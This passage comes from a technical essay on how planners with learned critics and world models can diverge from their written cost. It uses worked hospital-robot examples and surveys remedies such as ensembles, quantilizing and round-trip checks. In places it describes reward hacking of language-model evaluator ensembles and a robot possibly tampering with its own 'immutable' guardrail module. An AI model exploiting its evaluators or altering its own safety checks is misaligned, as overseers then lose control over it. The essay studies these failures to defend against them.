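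The slides also list unsolved problems. One is how to prevent "bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" when the world model is inaccurate, which is close to Byrnes's second problem. Another is learning the cost itself, by giving low cost to behaviour that the system has observed. A cost learned that way would have some of the same gaps as a system trained by imitation, because both depend on which situations the examples covered.

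Byrnes anticipated the defence that a position paper is vague about all its details. He compared the paper to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that spends only a few phrases on how the species will come to care about humans. He thinks researchers should settle that question before working on the rest.

### One guardrail and three claims

The word "immutable" can make three separate claims sound like one: that nothing alters the written cost, that the system measures it correctly, and that the plans it chooses do well by it. The rule "keep 1 metre from people" is a useful test case because it is much simpler than "humans are content". A designer might write it as

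$$g(\hat z_t) = w\,\max\bigl(0,\; 1-\hat d(\hat z_t)\bigr),$$

where $\hat d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest person, as a network computes it from the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$, and $w$ is the weight of the guardrail. The cost is zero at 1 metre or more and rises as the robot gets closer.

**Nothing alters the written cost.** Making the cost immutable is meant to ensure this, and it mostly does. Suppose the robot finds that it delivers medicine faster when it brushes past people. If its caution were only a learned habit, further training for speed could gradually remove it. With a hard-wired cost, the limit stays at 1 metre however much the robot learns.

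The weight is less secure, because the configurator can change it to suit the task. If the configurator learned to lower $w$ in crowded corridors, the robot would pass closer to people without any change to the guardrail's code. The designer would have to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrails, including their weights. Leventov also raises the possibility that a robot able to tamper with its own parts could change the "immutable" module. Making a module untrainable stops learning from changing it, but anyone or anything with access to the computer that stores it could still do so.

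**The system measures the cost correctly.** A laser scanner can measure the robot's present distance from an object, but a learned network has to decide whether the object is a person. For future states, $\hat d$ depends on learned networks throughout. If the network fails to recognize people in wheelchairs, the guardrail will not protect them. Freezing the network would make this worse, because the robot could not learn from its near misses and the error would remain until an engineer replaced it.

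Even small errors in $\hat d$ can weaken the guardrail when the planner searches many plans. Suppose $\hat d$ is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and are independent from plan to plan. A plan that would really pass 80 centimetres from a person then has about a 2 percent chance of being read as passing at 1 metre or more. Among a hundred such plans, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one gets such a reading and incurs no penalty. If passing closer saves time, the planner will favour that plan. Errors shared between plans make this less likely, but many planners try thousands of plans.

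A robot made to keep 1 metre from every object would not need to recognize people, but it could not go through an ordinary door or hand a patient a cup of water. LeCun's case is therefore strongest for terms such as battery level or joint force, which sensors measure directly, although the planner still has to predict their future values. It is weaker for distance from people, and weakest for whether people are content.

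**The planner chooses plans with a low cost.** Suppose that $\hat d$ is perfect and nobody can change $w$. The robot can take a short route in 10 seconds, passing 40 centimetres from a person for 2 of them, or a detour in 25 seconds. Each second adds 1 to the cost, and the guardrail applies once per second. The short route has a cost of $10 + 1.2w$, and the detour has a cost of 25. With a weight of 10, the short route's cost is 22, so the planner takes it and breaks the rule. With a weight of 20, its cost is 34, so the planner takes the detour. If the detour took 40 seconds, the planner would break the rule even with a weight of 20.

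LeCun says the system must "obey and optimize" its guardrails, but a planner that adds them to the other costs only has to optimize the total. His Brown slides also describe guardrails as constraints. If the designer makes the distance guardrail a strict constraint, the planner rejects every plan that it predicts will come within 1 metre of a person, however much time the plan saves.

A strict constraint still depends on the world model's predictions. If the model predicts that a person will stand still and the person steps back, the robot may end up half a metre from them. Replanning helps if the robot sees the movement in time to brake. LeCun's Harvard slides suggest planning for the worst outcome that is plausible under the world model, which would make the robot leave room for a step in any direction. This would not help with an outcome that the model leaves out.

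The critic can also undermine the guardrail. Suppose the robot looks 3 seconds ahead and reaches a long corridor 1.5 metres wide, where it cannot pass anyone at the required distance. It has only ever used the corridor at night, so the critic predicts almost no guardrail cost beyond the horizon. This time it arrives just before visiting hours. The next 3 seconds look clear, so it goes in, and people soon approach from both ends. Every plan now breaks the rule. The planner can still pick the least bad plan if the rule is a penalty, but if it is a strict constraint, no plan is allowed, and standing still does not restore the distance.

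In the corridor, the guardrail was unaltered and the system measured it correctly, but the robot still violated it. The same thing happens in Go, where the rules fix what counts as a win and a program can check exactly who has won, so the first two claims hold for KataGo. The original version still lost nearly every game to the cyclic attack. The attackers did not need to change KataGo's objective, as a jailbreak is supposed to do, because KataGo was playing to win in every one of those games.

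## Which objective does the system pursue, the written cost or the critic's?

Saying that KataGo was playing to win in the games it lost treats its designers' objective as its own. Another description is that it was playing for positions its network rated highly. Both descriptions fit KataGo's moves until the network rates a position incorrectly.

### Four things "objective" can mean

A planner's objective can mean any of four functions. The *written cost* is the function the designer specified. The *score* is the function the search evaluates, including the critic's estimate. The *effective objective* is the function that best predicts the system's choices across many situations, whatever its code contains. The *training target* is the function that further training moves the critic towards.

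An engineer can look up the written cost and the score in the system's code and weights, but has to infer the effective objective from the system's behaviour. The training target depends on what data the engineers collect and how they train on it.

All four lead to the same choices if the learned parts are accurate on every plan the planner considers. Let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest written cost that any behaviour could achieve from state $s$ onwards. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) calls this function the ideal critic. In the symbols used so far, and with predictable outcomes,

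$$V^*(s_0) = \min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1} c(s_t) + \gamma^H V^*(s_H)\right].$$

If the planner has an exact world model and the ideal critic, the bracket is a plan's score with the sign reversed, so the plan with the best score is also the best by the written cost. The system's choices can then be predicted from the written cost, and the critic has no errors on those plans for training to correct. The equation holds only if the same discount factor is applied to costs within the horizon, to the critic's estimate, and to the costs the critic learned from. If the factors differ, the planner solves a different problem, even if the critic has learned its target perfectly.

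An error in the critic separates the score from the written cost, but the effective objective can also differ from the score. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a planner with a wrong world model can still act optimally by the written cost if it evaluates a suitably modified cost instead. (NMPC is a form of model-predictive control.) The modified cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

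$$\tilde c(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(\hat s')\right],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the real cost of taking that action and acting perfectly afterwards, and $\hat s'$ is the next state that the wrong model predicts.

Suppose a robot can take a ramp or a lift, and future costs are not discounted. The ramp costs 2 and leads to a place from which the rest of the trip costs 12, but the world model predicts a different place, from which the rest would cost 6. The lift costs 3, and the model correctly predicts that the rest of the trip costs 8. Using the written cost, the planner computes a total of 8 for the ramp and 11 for the lift, so it takes the ramp, and the trip actually costs 14. The formula raises the ramp's immediate cost from 2 to 8 and leaves the lift's at 3. The planner then computes 14 for the ramp and 11 for the lift, so it takes the lift.

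The robot chooses the actions that minimize the written cost, though an engineer who read only the modified cost might conclude that it is built to avoid ramps. The correction cancels the model's error, and if the model is exact, the two costs are the same. Since nobody knows $Q^*$ in advance, Gros and Zanon propose learning the modified cost from data.

A critic can also be trained on a target that differs from the written cost. Hu and Xu train theirs on the number of steps between a state and a goal that appears later in the same recording. Suppose the recorded robot wandered for 50 steps between two places that are 10 steps apart. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1 per step, the target is 39.5, whereas the shortest path would give 9.6. Training on more recordings of the same kind brings the critic's estimate closer to the average recorded time, which may be much longer than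 the shortest possible time.

LeCun also lets the critic contain terms that do not forecast the intrinsic cost. The system can watch expert teachers, infer an objective that would explain their behaviour, and add it to the critic. If that objective conflicts with the intrinsic cost, more training on the teachers' behaviour will not resolve the conflict. With some other methods, it is unclear what the critic learns. According to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one way of training a planner's critic does not in general reach $V^*$, and what it does reach "remains unclear".

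### A delivery robot with three routes

A hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The written cost is 1 for each minute and 10 for each collision, and a sensor on the front bumper detects collisions.

The main corridor takes 12 minutes. The courtyard takes 8 minutes to drive, plus a 10-minute wait for someone to unlock a door. The service passage takes 9 minutes, but the robot's rear corner, which has no sensor, hits a parked trolley there. The true costs are therefore 12, 18 and 19.

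The planner simulates only the first few seconds, which cost the same on every route, so its choice of route depends on the critic's estimates. These start at 15 for the corridor, 8 for the courtyard and 10 for the passage. After each delivery, engineers retrain the critic until its estimate for the route taken matches the cost the robot recorded. For simplicity, this example assumes that retraining leaves the other two estimates unchanged. Before the fourth delivery, the engineers also fit a sensor to the robot's rear.

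| Delivery | Corridor estimate | Courtyard estimate | Passage estimate | Route taken | Recorded cost | True cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15 | 8 | 10 | Courtyard | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 | 10 | Passage | 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 9 | Passage | 9 | 19 |
| 4 (rear sensor fitted) | 15 | 18 | 9 | Passage | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 19 | Corridor | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 19 | Corridor | 12 | 12 |

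The courtyard error disappears after one delivery because the robot's clock records the wait at the door. The passage error remains after retraining. The second delivery lowers the estimate from 10 to 9, which is closer to the recorded cost but further from the true cost. Without the rear sensor, the robot would use the passage indefinitely. The written cost still assigns 10 to a collision, but the system does not measure that cost correctly.

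The critic also overestimates the cost of the corridor, and that error lasts as long as another route has a lower estimated cost. Correcting it alone would not have changed the robot's route, because the corridor's corrected cost of 12 is still higher than the critic's estimate of 9 for the passage. The new sensor corrects the passage estimate directly, and the robot then tries the corridor and finds that it is the best route.

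### The case for the written cost

The critic depends on the written cost, but not the reverse. If the hospital decides that waiting at doors should cost nothing, the engineers can change the written cost, recompute the costs in the old records and retrain the critic, and its estimate for the courtyard will fall to 8. If someone instead edits the critic's weights to give the same estimate, retraining after the next trip through the courtyard will undo the edit. A defender of the written cost can therefore argue that it is the robot's objective and that the critic is a current estimate of how to achieve it.

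This also gives a reason to call the first trip through the courtyard a mistake. The choice alone does not establish that, because any critic is exactly right about some cost. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a fixed way of behaving, value functions and costs that depend only on the state correspond one to one. If $V$ lists the critic's estimate for every state, and $T$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, the cost that the critic would be right about is

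$$c_V = V - \gamma T V.$$

Without discounting, the implied cost of a stretch of the route is the critic's estimate at its start minus the estimate at its end. Suppose the critic estimates 4 just before the courtyard door and 4 just after it. The implied cost of waiting at the door is then 0, while the written cost is 10. The first delivery alone can't show whether the robot wrongly predicted that the door would be open or assigned no cost to waiting there. But the robot didn't use the courtyard again after the wait, which fits only the wrong prediction, since a robot that assigned no cost to waiting would have gone back.

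In tests by Spieler and Behnke, data from the planner reduced the critic's errors. The tests show this kind of correction only for underestimates of the return.

### The case for the critic

When the robot chooses a route, only the critic's output matters. The written cost affected the critic's training, but changing it now, without retraining, would not change any of the routes in the table. Similarly, a person who learned their goals from a teacher does not come to have different goals just because the teacher later changes their mind.

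*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* treats the learned estimate, rather than the horizon, as the main thing to design, because a few steps of lookahead correct much of the error in a reasonably accurate critic. But the planner's search favours plans for which the critic's estimates are least accurate.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) found that the data a planner collects can make a critic less accurate. The researchers added the planning method of TD-MPC2 to MR.Q, which acts through a trained policy without search. Performance fell on 16 of 17 simulated control tasks. The same method improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of them, although the two systems' world models were about equally accurate.

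Chang and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the returns the planner achieved. Adding search made the critic substantially overestimate those returns in nearly every environment. Like Lin and colleagues, they blame the mismatch between the policy and the planner. The critic must estimate the value of actions the robot did not try, and training uses those estimates as part of the target.

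A written cost also cannot correct the critic's errors about places the robot never goes, such as the corridor in the first four deliveries, and it may not correct errors that the robot does not survive. Suppose a fourth route crosses the top of a staircase, and the critic estimates its cost at 5. The robot takes that route first, falls and breaks. If the fall destroys the robot's memory, the record cannot be used to correct the critic. If engineers recover the memory, they can use the record to protect other robots, but it comes too late to prevent this fall.

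The better answer depends on how far ahead one wants to predict the robot's behaviour. The critic's estimates predict the route of the next delivery. The recorded cost predicts the route a month from now, provided that the robot tries the alternatives and survives them, and that engineers keep retraining the critic on the results. The written cost predicts the robot's behaviour only as far as the recorded cost matches it. I would therefore specify a time span when naming a single objective for the whole system, including its training.

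### Tests that could tell them apart

One test is to change the written cost while the critic stays frozen. Suppose the hospital adds a penalty of 20 for entering the service passage. The robot would still set out for the passage, and would reconsider only when the entrance came within the few seconds it simulates. The test separates choices that depend on the written part of the score, which change at once, from those that depend on the critic.

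van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed an experiment that comes close to this, based on the way neuroscientists distinguish habit from deliberation in people and animals. An agent learns a task with two exits, worth 4 and 2. The experimenters then lower the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in a small area around it, which it can't leave except by ending the episode. Finally, they place the agent midway between the exits. It has seen everything it needs to know to head for the other exit. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), which uses a simplified version of the test, explains that an agent with a model should be able to carry new information to places it has not visited recently. The critic is not frozen here, but its estimates for distant places stay out of date unless the agent uses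 its model to revise them.

In a small grid world, an agent that recomputed all its values from its learned model switched exits immediately. Another agent learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state. It lost the equivalent of about 1,700 training steps to wrong choices. Q-learning, which has no model, lost about 39,500.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) reports that larger systems also failed to adapt. MuZero had failed in the original experiments, and the researchers suspect that this was partly because it updates its critic only for states it visits. They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted. When the systems kept their old data, their learned reward models kept overestimating the first target. DreamerV2 learned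 the new reward after the researchers cleared the old data, but it forgot the rewards everywhere else.

MuZero's failure is the most relevant because MuZero searches with a critic. PlaNet searches without one, and DreamerV2 acts through a trained policy, so their failures mainly show that a learned copy of the reward can go out of date. All three systems are several years old, and newer ones may adapt better.

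A second test is to retrain the critic on the same data with a different random seed, and so different starting weights, and see which plans change. If the planner chooses a plan with only one seed, the plan's high score probably came from a guess that the data did not constrain. If it chooses the plan with every seed, the cause is more likely to be the data, the training method or the written cost. Chang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such guesses matter. Their improved system trains ten critics together and scores each plan by the lowest of their value estimates. Using the average instead reduced performance on all four groups of tasks, though only slightly on two. This suggests that the critics disagree about some of the plans the search favours, but it does not show which plans a new seed would change.

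The third test compares the score with the outcome as the search budget grows. Tian and colleagues did this by carrying out the plan after every round. In every case where they could compare a failing plan with a successful one found earlier, 61 problems on Wall and 21 on Cube, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. The planner was therefore improving its own score when it replaced a plan that worked with one that failed. However, these planners had no trained critic.

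The hospital robot's two errors would respond differently to such checks:

| Check | Courtyard, before the first delivery | Passage, before the rear sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the critic from another seed | Estimate probably changes | Estimate stays near 9 |
| Compare the estimate with the recorded cost | Gap of 10 | No gap |
| Compare the estimate with the true cost, including damage that staff find | Gap of 10 | Gap of 10 |

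A new seed does not remove the error in the passage estimate, because the error comes from the records. To find it, someone has to measure the outcome independently of the sensors that feed the critic. Tian and colleagues could do this because their simulator gave the true position of every object. In the hospital, someone would have to inspect the trolleys.

### What coherence theorems settle

One might also try to identify the objective using theorems about consistent choice. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent choosing between gambles acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, provided its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never go in a circle. Small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference, and mixing each of two gambles with the same third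 one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. The agent's choices between gambles then determine the utility function, apart from its zero point and unit.

The theorem's four conditions do not determine the agent's preferences. A robot that minimizes the true cost of its trips can satisfy all four, and so can a robot that minimizes minutes plus front-bumper collisions. Consistency is therefore no evidence that a planner pursues the written cost. Putting a cost into the code is not enough to show this either, because the theorem is about choices, and a planner's choices can be consistent with each other but conflict with the cost in its code.

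It is also hard to recover a unique function from a robot's ordinary behaviour, which never includes most of the gambles in the theorem. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) restates a result that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. If $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, then the rewards

$$r(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

lead to the same best behaviour, where $s'$ is the next state. For example, the hospital could pay the robot 5 for entering the courtyard and charge it 5 for leaving. On any trip that starts and ends elsewhere, the two amounts cancel, so the robot's routes would not reveal whether this rule existed. An effective objective is therefore a family of functions that predict the same choices. This doesn't prevent a comparison between the written cost and the critic's score, though, because the two favour different routes in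 the hospital, and one can see which route the robot takes.

*Money-pump arguments* give a practical reason to expect consistency. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original item and less money. According to the argument, a capable agent will tend to drop such preferences because they are costly.

A planner can fall into a similar loop even though every search maximizes the same score. Suppose a robot looks one step ahead, and each step costs 1. At a junction, the critic estimates a remaining cost of 10 from the left corridor and 13 from the right one. The robot compares 11 with 14 and goes left. Once it is in the left corridor, the critic estimates 20 from the next point along the corridor and 11 from the junction. The robot compares 21 with 12 and turns back. At the junction it goes left again, and if the critic is frozen,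 it repeats this until the battery is empty.

Wan and colleagues saw something similar in their grid world. After the reward changed, an agent that updated only its current state's value mostly moved back and forth and reached neither exit. A model-free agent that still headed for the old exit, now worth 1, earned more. No simple preference for either exit explains the first agent's behaviour. One can always invent a utility function that values walking back and forth, but it would help little in predicting what the agent does elsewhere.

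Updating the critic can end the loop at the junction. Suppose at each step the robot replaces its estimate for the current place with the lowest total it just computed. After the first visit, the left corridor's estimate rises to 12, and the robot still goes left because the total is 13 on the left and 14 on the right. After the second visit, the left corridor's estimate rises to 14, which makes the left total 15, so the robot goes right.

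But updates also make the robot's choices inconsistent over time. In the first delivery it prefers the courtyard to the corridor, and by the fifth that preference has reversed. A person who changed routes after learning that a door was locked would not be irrational, because only their beliefs would have changed. It is harder to say that an update has changed only the critic's predictions, because the critic's single number combines what it predicts will happen with how much that matters.

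A small update can change which plan the system chooses when two plans are nearly tied. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the best behaviour depends on the reward, mainly to explain instability in language models. If the reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$ in any situation, the value of acting optimally changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Values therefore change smoothly, but the best action can switch abruptly when two actions have almost the same value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a change of 0.01 in the reward can move each value by up to 1, enough to reverse the order of two routes whose values differ by less than 2. Chang and colleagues compared the actions their system selected at intervals of 1,000 training steps. Across a wide range of environments, the actions chosen by search changed much more than those chosen by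 the policy network.

Replanning can reverse a choice even when the critic has learned its target perfectly and receives no updates. Suppose the planner does not discount costs within its horizon, but the critic learned with a discount factor of 0.9. A cost of 10 that lies five steps beyond the horizon counts as 5.9 at first, but as 10 once the robot has moved five steps closer. The robot may therefore set out on a route and turn back partway.

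Training tends to remove inconsistencies of this kind if their costs appear in the records, as the wasted minutes at the junction do. Training does not remove the robot's preference for the service passage. That preference is stable and contains no cycle, so nobody could use it as a money pump, yet the robot hits a trolley on every trip.

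## What limits exploitation, and what does each remedy cost?

A new sensor let the hospital robot's critic detect the damage, but only because the engineers knew where to put it. Usually nobody knows beforehand which plans a critic or a world model overrates, so a remedy has to work without that knowledge. Engineers can lengthen the planning horizon, but this helps only if the world model is accurate. They can also change how the planner scores plans, limit which plans it considers, compare each plan with its own prediction, or retrain the learned parts. Some of these remedies reduce the error in the score, which brings the effective objective closer to the written cost. Others only limit the harm the error can do.

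### Several critics instead of one

Critics that start from different random weights end up with somewhat different errors. A planner with several critics can score each plan by their average, by the lowest of their scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$S_{\text{pess}}(p) = \bar S(p) - \beta\,\sigma(p).$$

Here $\bar S(p)$ is the average score of plan $p$, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the critics' scores, and the designer chooses $\beta$. Suppose three critics all score plan A at 5, but score plan B at 3, 6 and 9. B has the higher average, 6 against 5. But its lowest score is 3, and with $\beta = 1$ the penalty reduces its average to about 3.6, so A ranks higher under both cautious rules. Researchers call such rules *pessimism*.

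*WOMBET* (2026) penalizes disagreement among several world models in this way, and proves that the planner then maximizes a lower bound on the true return. The proof assumes that the ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as the world model's error for every state and action. That assumption fails if all the models make the same mistake.

To see what happens then, write critic $i$'s score for a plan as

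$$S_i(p) = V(p) + b(p) + d_i(p),$$

where $V$ is the true value, $b$ is the error that all the critics share and $d_i$ is critic $i$'s own error. Averaging shrinks the $d_i$ but leaves $b$ as it was. The disagreement depends only on the $d_i$, because $b$ cancels when one critic's score is subtracted from another's. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about models that judge answers: search can exploit the shared part of the error, and disagreement carries no information about it.

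In the earlier example of a search over a thousand plans, true values and critic errors had the same spread, and the chosen plan was worth 2.29 on average. Averaging five critics with independent errors would raise this to 2.96, close to the 3.24 that a perfect critic would give. If the critics share half of the error variance, five of them give 2.56, and even an unlimited number would give only 2.65. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for language models that learn from an ensemble of reward models. If the ensemble's average is unbiased, the language model's quality approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of reward models. If the reward models share a bias, the language model instead approaches the behaviour that the biased average rates highest.

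Critics trained on the same records share the gaps and measurement errors in those records. Suppose the hospital robot has three critics, all trained on trips it recorded before it had a rear sensor. All three estimate a cost of 9 for the service passage, where the robot hits the trolley but the records don't show it. They have no records of the courtyard and estimate its cost at 5, 8 and 11. The average is 8, so the robot would choose the courtyard. A penalty on disagreement with $\beta = 1$ raises the courtyard's estimate to 10.4, and the robot takes the passage instead. A single trip through the courtyard would have corrected the error there, but further trips cannot correct the error about the passage.

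Experiments with language models show the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining, not just in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from the combined judgment of several evaluators. Late in training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell, as it had with a single evaluator.

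Ensembles of world models have a mixed record in planning. Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five world models, which raised success on Wall from 39 to 61 percent. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) found that, for a simulated robot that had to avoid moving obstacles, an ensemble of three models predicted better than a single learned model but led to worse plans.

Using several critics or world models takes more computing time, because the planner has to evaluate every critic or simulate every plan in every world model. Pessimism also discourages the robot from trying unfamiliar plans that might be good. In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) describe this as a trade-off that varies by task, noting that Chang and colleagues found pessimism critical on one set of humanoid tasks but sometimes harmful on a standard set of simpler control tasks.

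Their own planner, which extends BMPC, mostly averages. It simulates each plan in several world models and also averages over horizons:

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat Q_h,$$

where $\hat Q_h$ is the score if the planner simulates only the first $h$ actions and then asks the critic. If the critic overrates only the final state, by 15 points, a five-step average reduces the error to 3 points before discounting. But each $\hat Q_h$ describes a different course of action, because after step $h$ the policy takes over from the plan. The average therefore undervalues a plan that pays off only if the robot completes it.

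Evers and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble when the system replans from stored states to produce training targets for its policy. The robot never carries out those plans, so experience may never correct their errors. The system matched BMPC's final performance with 57 percent fewer environment steps, but that result combines all the changes, including some to the training procedure, so it doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed.

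Averaging the critics' scores brings the result closer to the true value to the extent that their errors differ. Penalizing disagreement goes further and changes the objective, because the planner then also favors plans on which the critics agree. Searching harder against such a score will tend to find plans that all the critics overrate.

### Keeping the search close to the data

A planner can exploit an error in the critic only if its search reaches the affected plan. Hu and Xu therefore searched over the random inputs of a trained policy, and the cross-entropy method succeeded four times as often as when it chose actions freely. But a planner restricted this way can do little that the recordings don't contain. If nobody drove the hospital robot down the main corridor, a planner that stays near the recordings won't discover that the corridor is the best route.

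The recordings can also go out of date. TD-M(PC)² and a similar system, BOOM, train the policy to stay near the actions the robot actually took. According to Evers and colleagues, this greatly improves performance on tasks with many controls, but late in training it keeps the policy close to actions recorded when the robot was less capable. BMPC computes fresh targets instead, which brings back the problem that the critic has not been trained on them.

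Pham and Bera start the search near the data and add another test of the outcome. In their planner, LEAP, a network trained on expert recordings proposes a plan, and gradient steps improve it. A decoder then translates the last two predicted latent states into numerical descriptions of the scene, and the plan has to end near the goal in both the latent features and these descriptions. Average success on four tasks was 94.8 percent with LEAP, up from 77.5 percent with the cross-entropy method, and planning took 0.08 seconds longer per trial. LEAP also requires expert recordings and thousands of states with numerical labels.

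The decoder and the original score use the same predicted states, so if the world model wrongly predicts that a block will reach its target, both may rate the plan as successful. Pham and Bera say that neither measure guarantees that a plan stays within the data.

*Clipping*, which forces every action into the range found in the training data, takes almost no computation. It helped the cross-entropy method on Wall but lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom, presumably because some good plans need actions outside that range. Success fell on TwoRoom even though the planner later lost only 1 percent of the problems it had solved, down from 7 percent without clipping. A long search can also get around the limit by combining actions within the range, as it did on Cube.

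*Stopping early* limits the search. Tian and colleagues used separate practice problems to choose a stopping round for each task. On Wall and Cube, this did as well as the best round chosen in hindsight. The method requires carrying out plans on the practice problems, and the best round may change when the world model or the task does.

A planner can search less without losing much plan quality, because the best plan in a sample improves only slowly as the sample grows. For normally distributed qualities, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bounds the average quality of the best of $N$ samples at $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. However, searching less does not correct errors in the critic's score.

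### Quantilizing

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as a way to limit the damage without knowing where the errors are. It picks a plan at random from the best-scored fraction $q$ of a distribution that the designer trusts, such as the plans of human operators, instead of taking the best-scored plan. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the proposal with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

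If $p(a)$ is the probability of plan $a$ under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses $a$ with probability $p(a)/q$ if it belongs to the top fraction, and never chooses it otherwise. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore

$$\sum_{a \in \text{top } q} \frac{p(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a).$$

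The right-hand side is the trusted distribution's expected harm divided by $q$. With $q = 0.01$, a planner could draw 1,000 plans from the operators' distribution, sort them by score, and carry out one of the top ten at random. If one operator plan in 100,000 would injure someone, the quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan is at most one in 1,000, no matter how much the critic overrates it.

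The earlier trap example shows the effect of $q$. One plan in a thousand was a trap worth −10. The critic scored traps at 5 and every other plan correctly.

| Fraction $q$ | Largest increase in expected harm | Chance of choosing a trap | Average true value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | none | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 20 times | 2% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 10% | 1.4 |
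| 0.001 | 1,000 times | almost 100% | −10.0 |

At $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer is as likely to choose a trap as the bound allows, because every trap scores above nearly every other plan. It still does much better than a planner that takes the best of a thousand plans, and that planner averaged −5.1. At $q = 0.001$, the top fraction is almost all traps.

Taking the best of $N$ sampled plans also bounds the harm, since the chosen plan can't do more harm than all $N$ plans together. But that bound is $N$ times the trusted distribution's harm, so it grows with the search. With a fixed $q$, the planner can sample a million plans without raising the bound. However, the planner must keep sampling from the trusted distribution. The cross-entropy method loses the guarantee because it shifts its distribution after every round.

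*when to use quantilization* restates another of Taylor's results, that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score if no plan may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Setting $q$ to 1 amounts to imitating that distribution. A smaller $q$ raises the expected score but weakens the guarantee.

When the critic's errors are normally distributed and there are no traps, the caution modestly reduces the true value of the chosen plan. In the search over a thousand plans, choosing at random from the top 1 percent gives an average true value of 1.88 instead of 2.29.

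The guarantee is harder to use than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. The bound also applies to each choice separately, so the risk adds up. A robot that quantilizes ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour. If one trusted plan in a million is harmful, the bound at $q = 0.01$ allows up to 3.6 harmful choices an hour on average.

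Harm can also depend on repetition. An operator who drives past the ambulance entrance once a month might do no harm, while a robot that chose the same route every day would cause delays. A quantilizer limits how far the planner can move from a trusted way of acting in pursuit of the score, but it does not bring the score closer to the written cost.

### Reading the actions back

The actions in a plan should match its predicted states. Tian and colleagues test this with what they call the *round-trip check*. They train a small network on recorded frames to infer which action moved the scene from one latent state to the next, then apply it to each step of a predicted plan. If the planned action is a move of four units but the network infers a move of two from the predicted states, the plan gets a penalty.

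Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions. Many different blocks lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. If $s(a_t)$ is the sum for block $t$, $g$ is the network and $H$ is the number of blocks, the mismatch is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimizes $\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$, where $\hat c$ is the usual predicted cost. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts in every round so that the scales of the two terms do not matter.

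Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 10 and a mismatch of 6, while a good plan has a predicted cost of 14 and a mismatch of 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 16 and 15, so the planner chooses the good plan. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 13 and 14.5, so it chooses the bad one. The check only has to penalize bad plans by more than the world model's error favours them; it doesn't have to identify them reliably.

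Tian and colleagues compared the check with several other remedies. These are the success rates without replanning:

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy method, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| With clipped actions | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| With early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| With a penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| With a check on each single action | 64% | 71% | 78% |
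| With the round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

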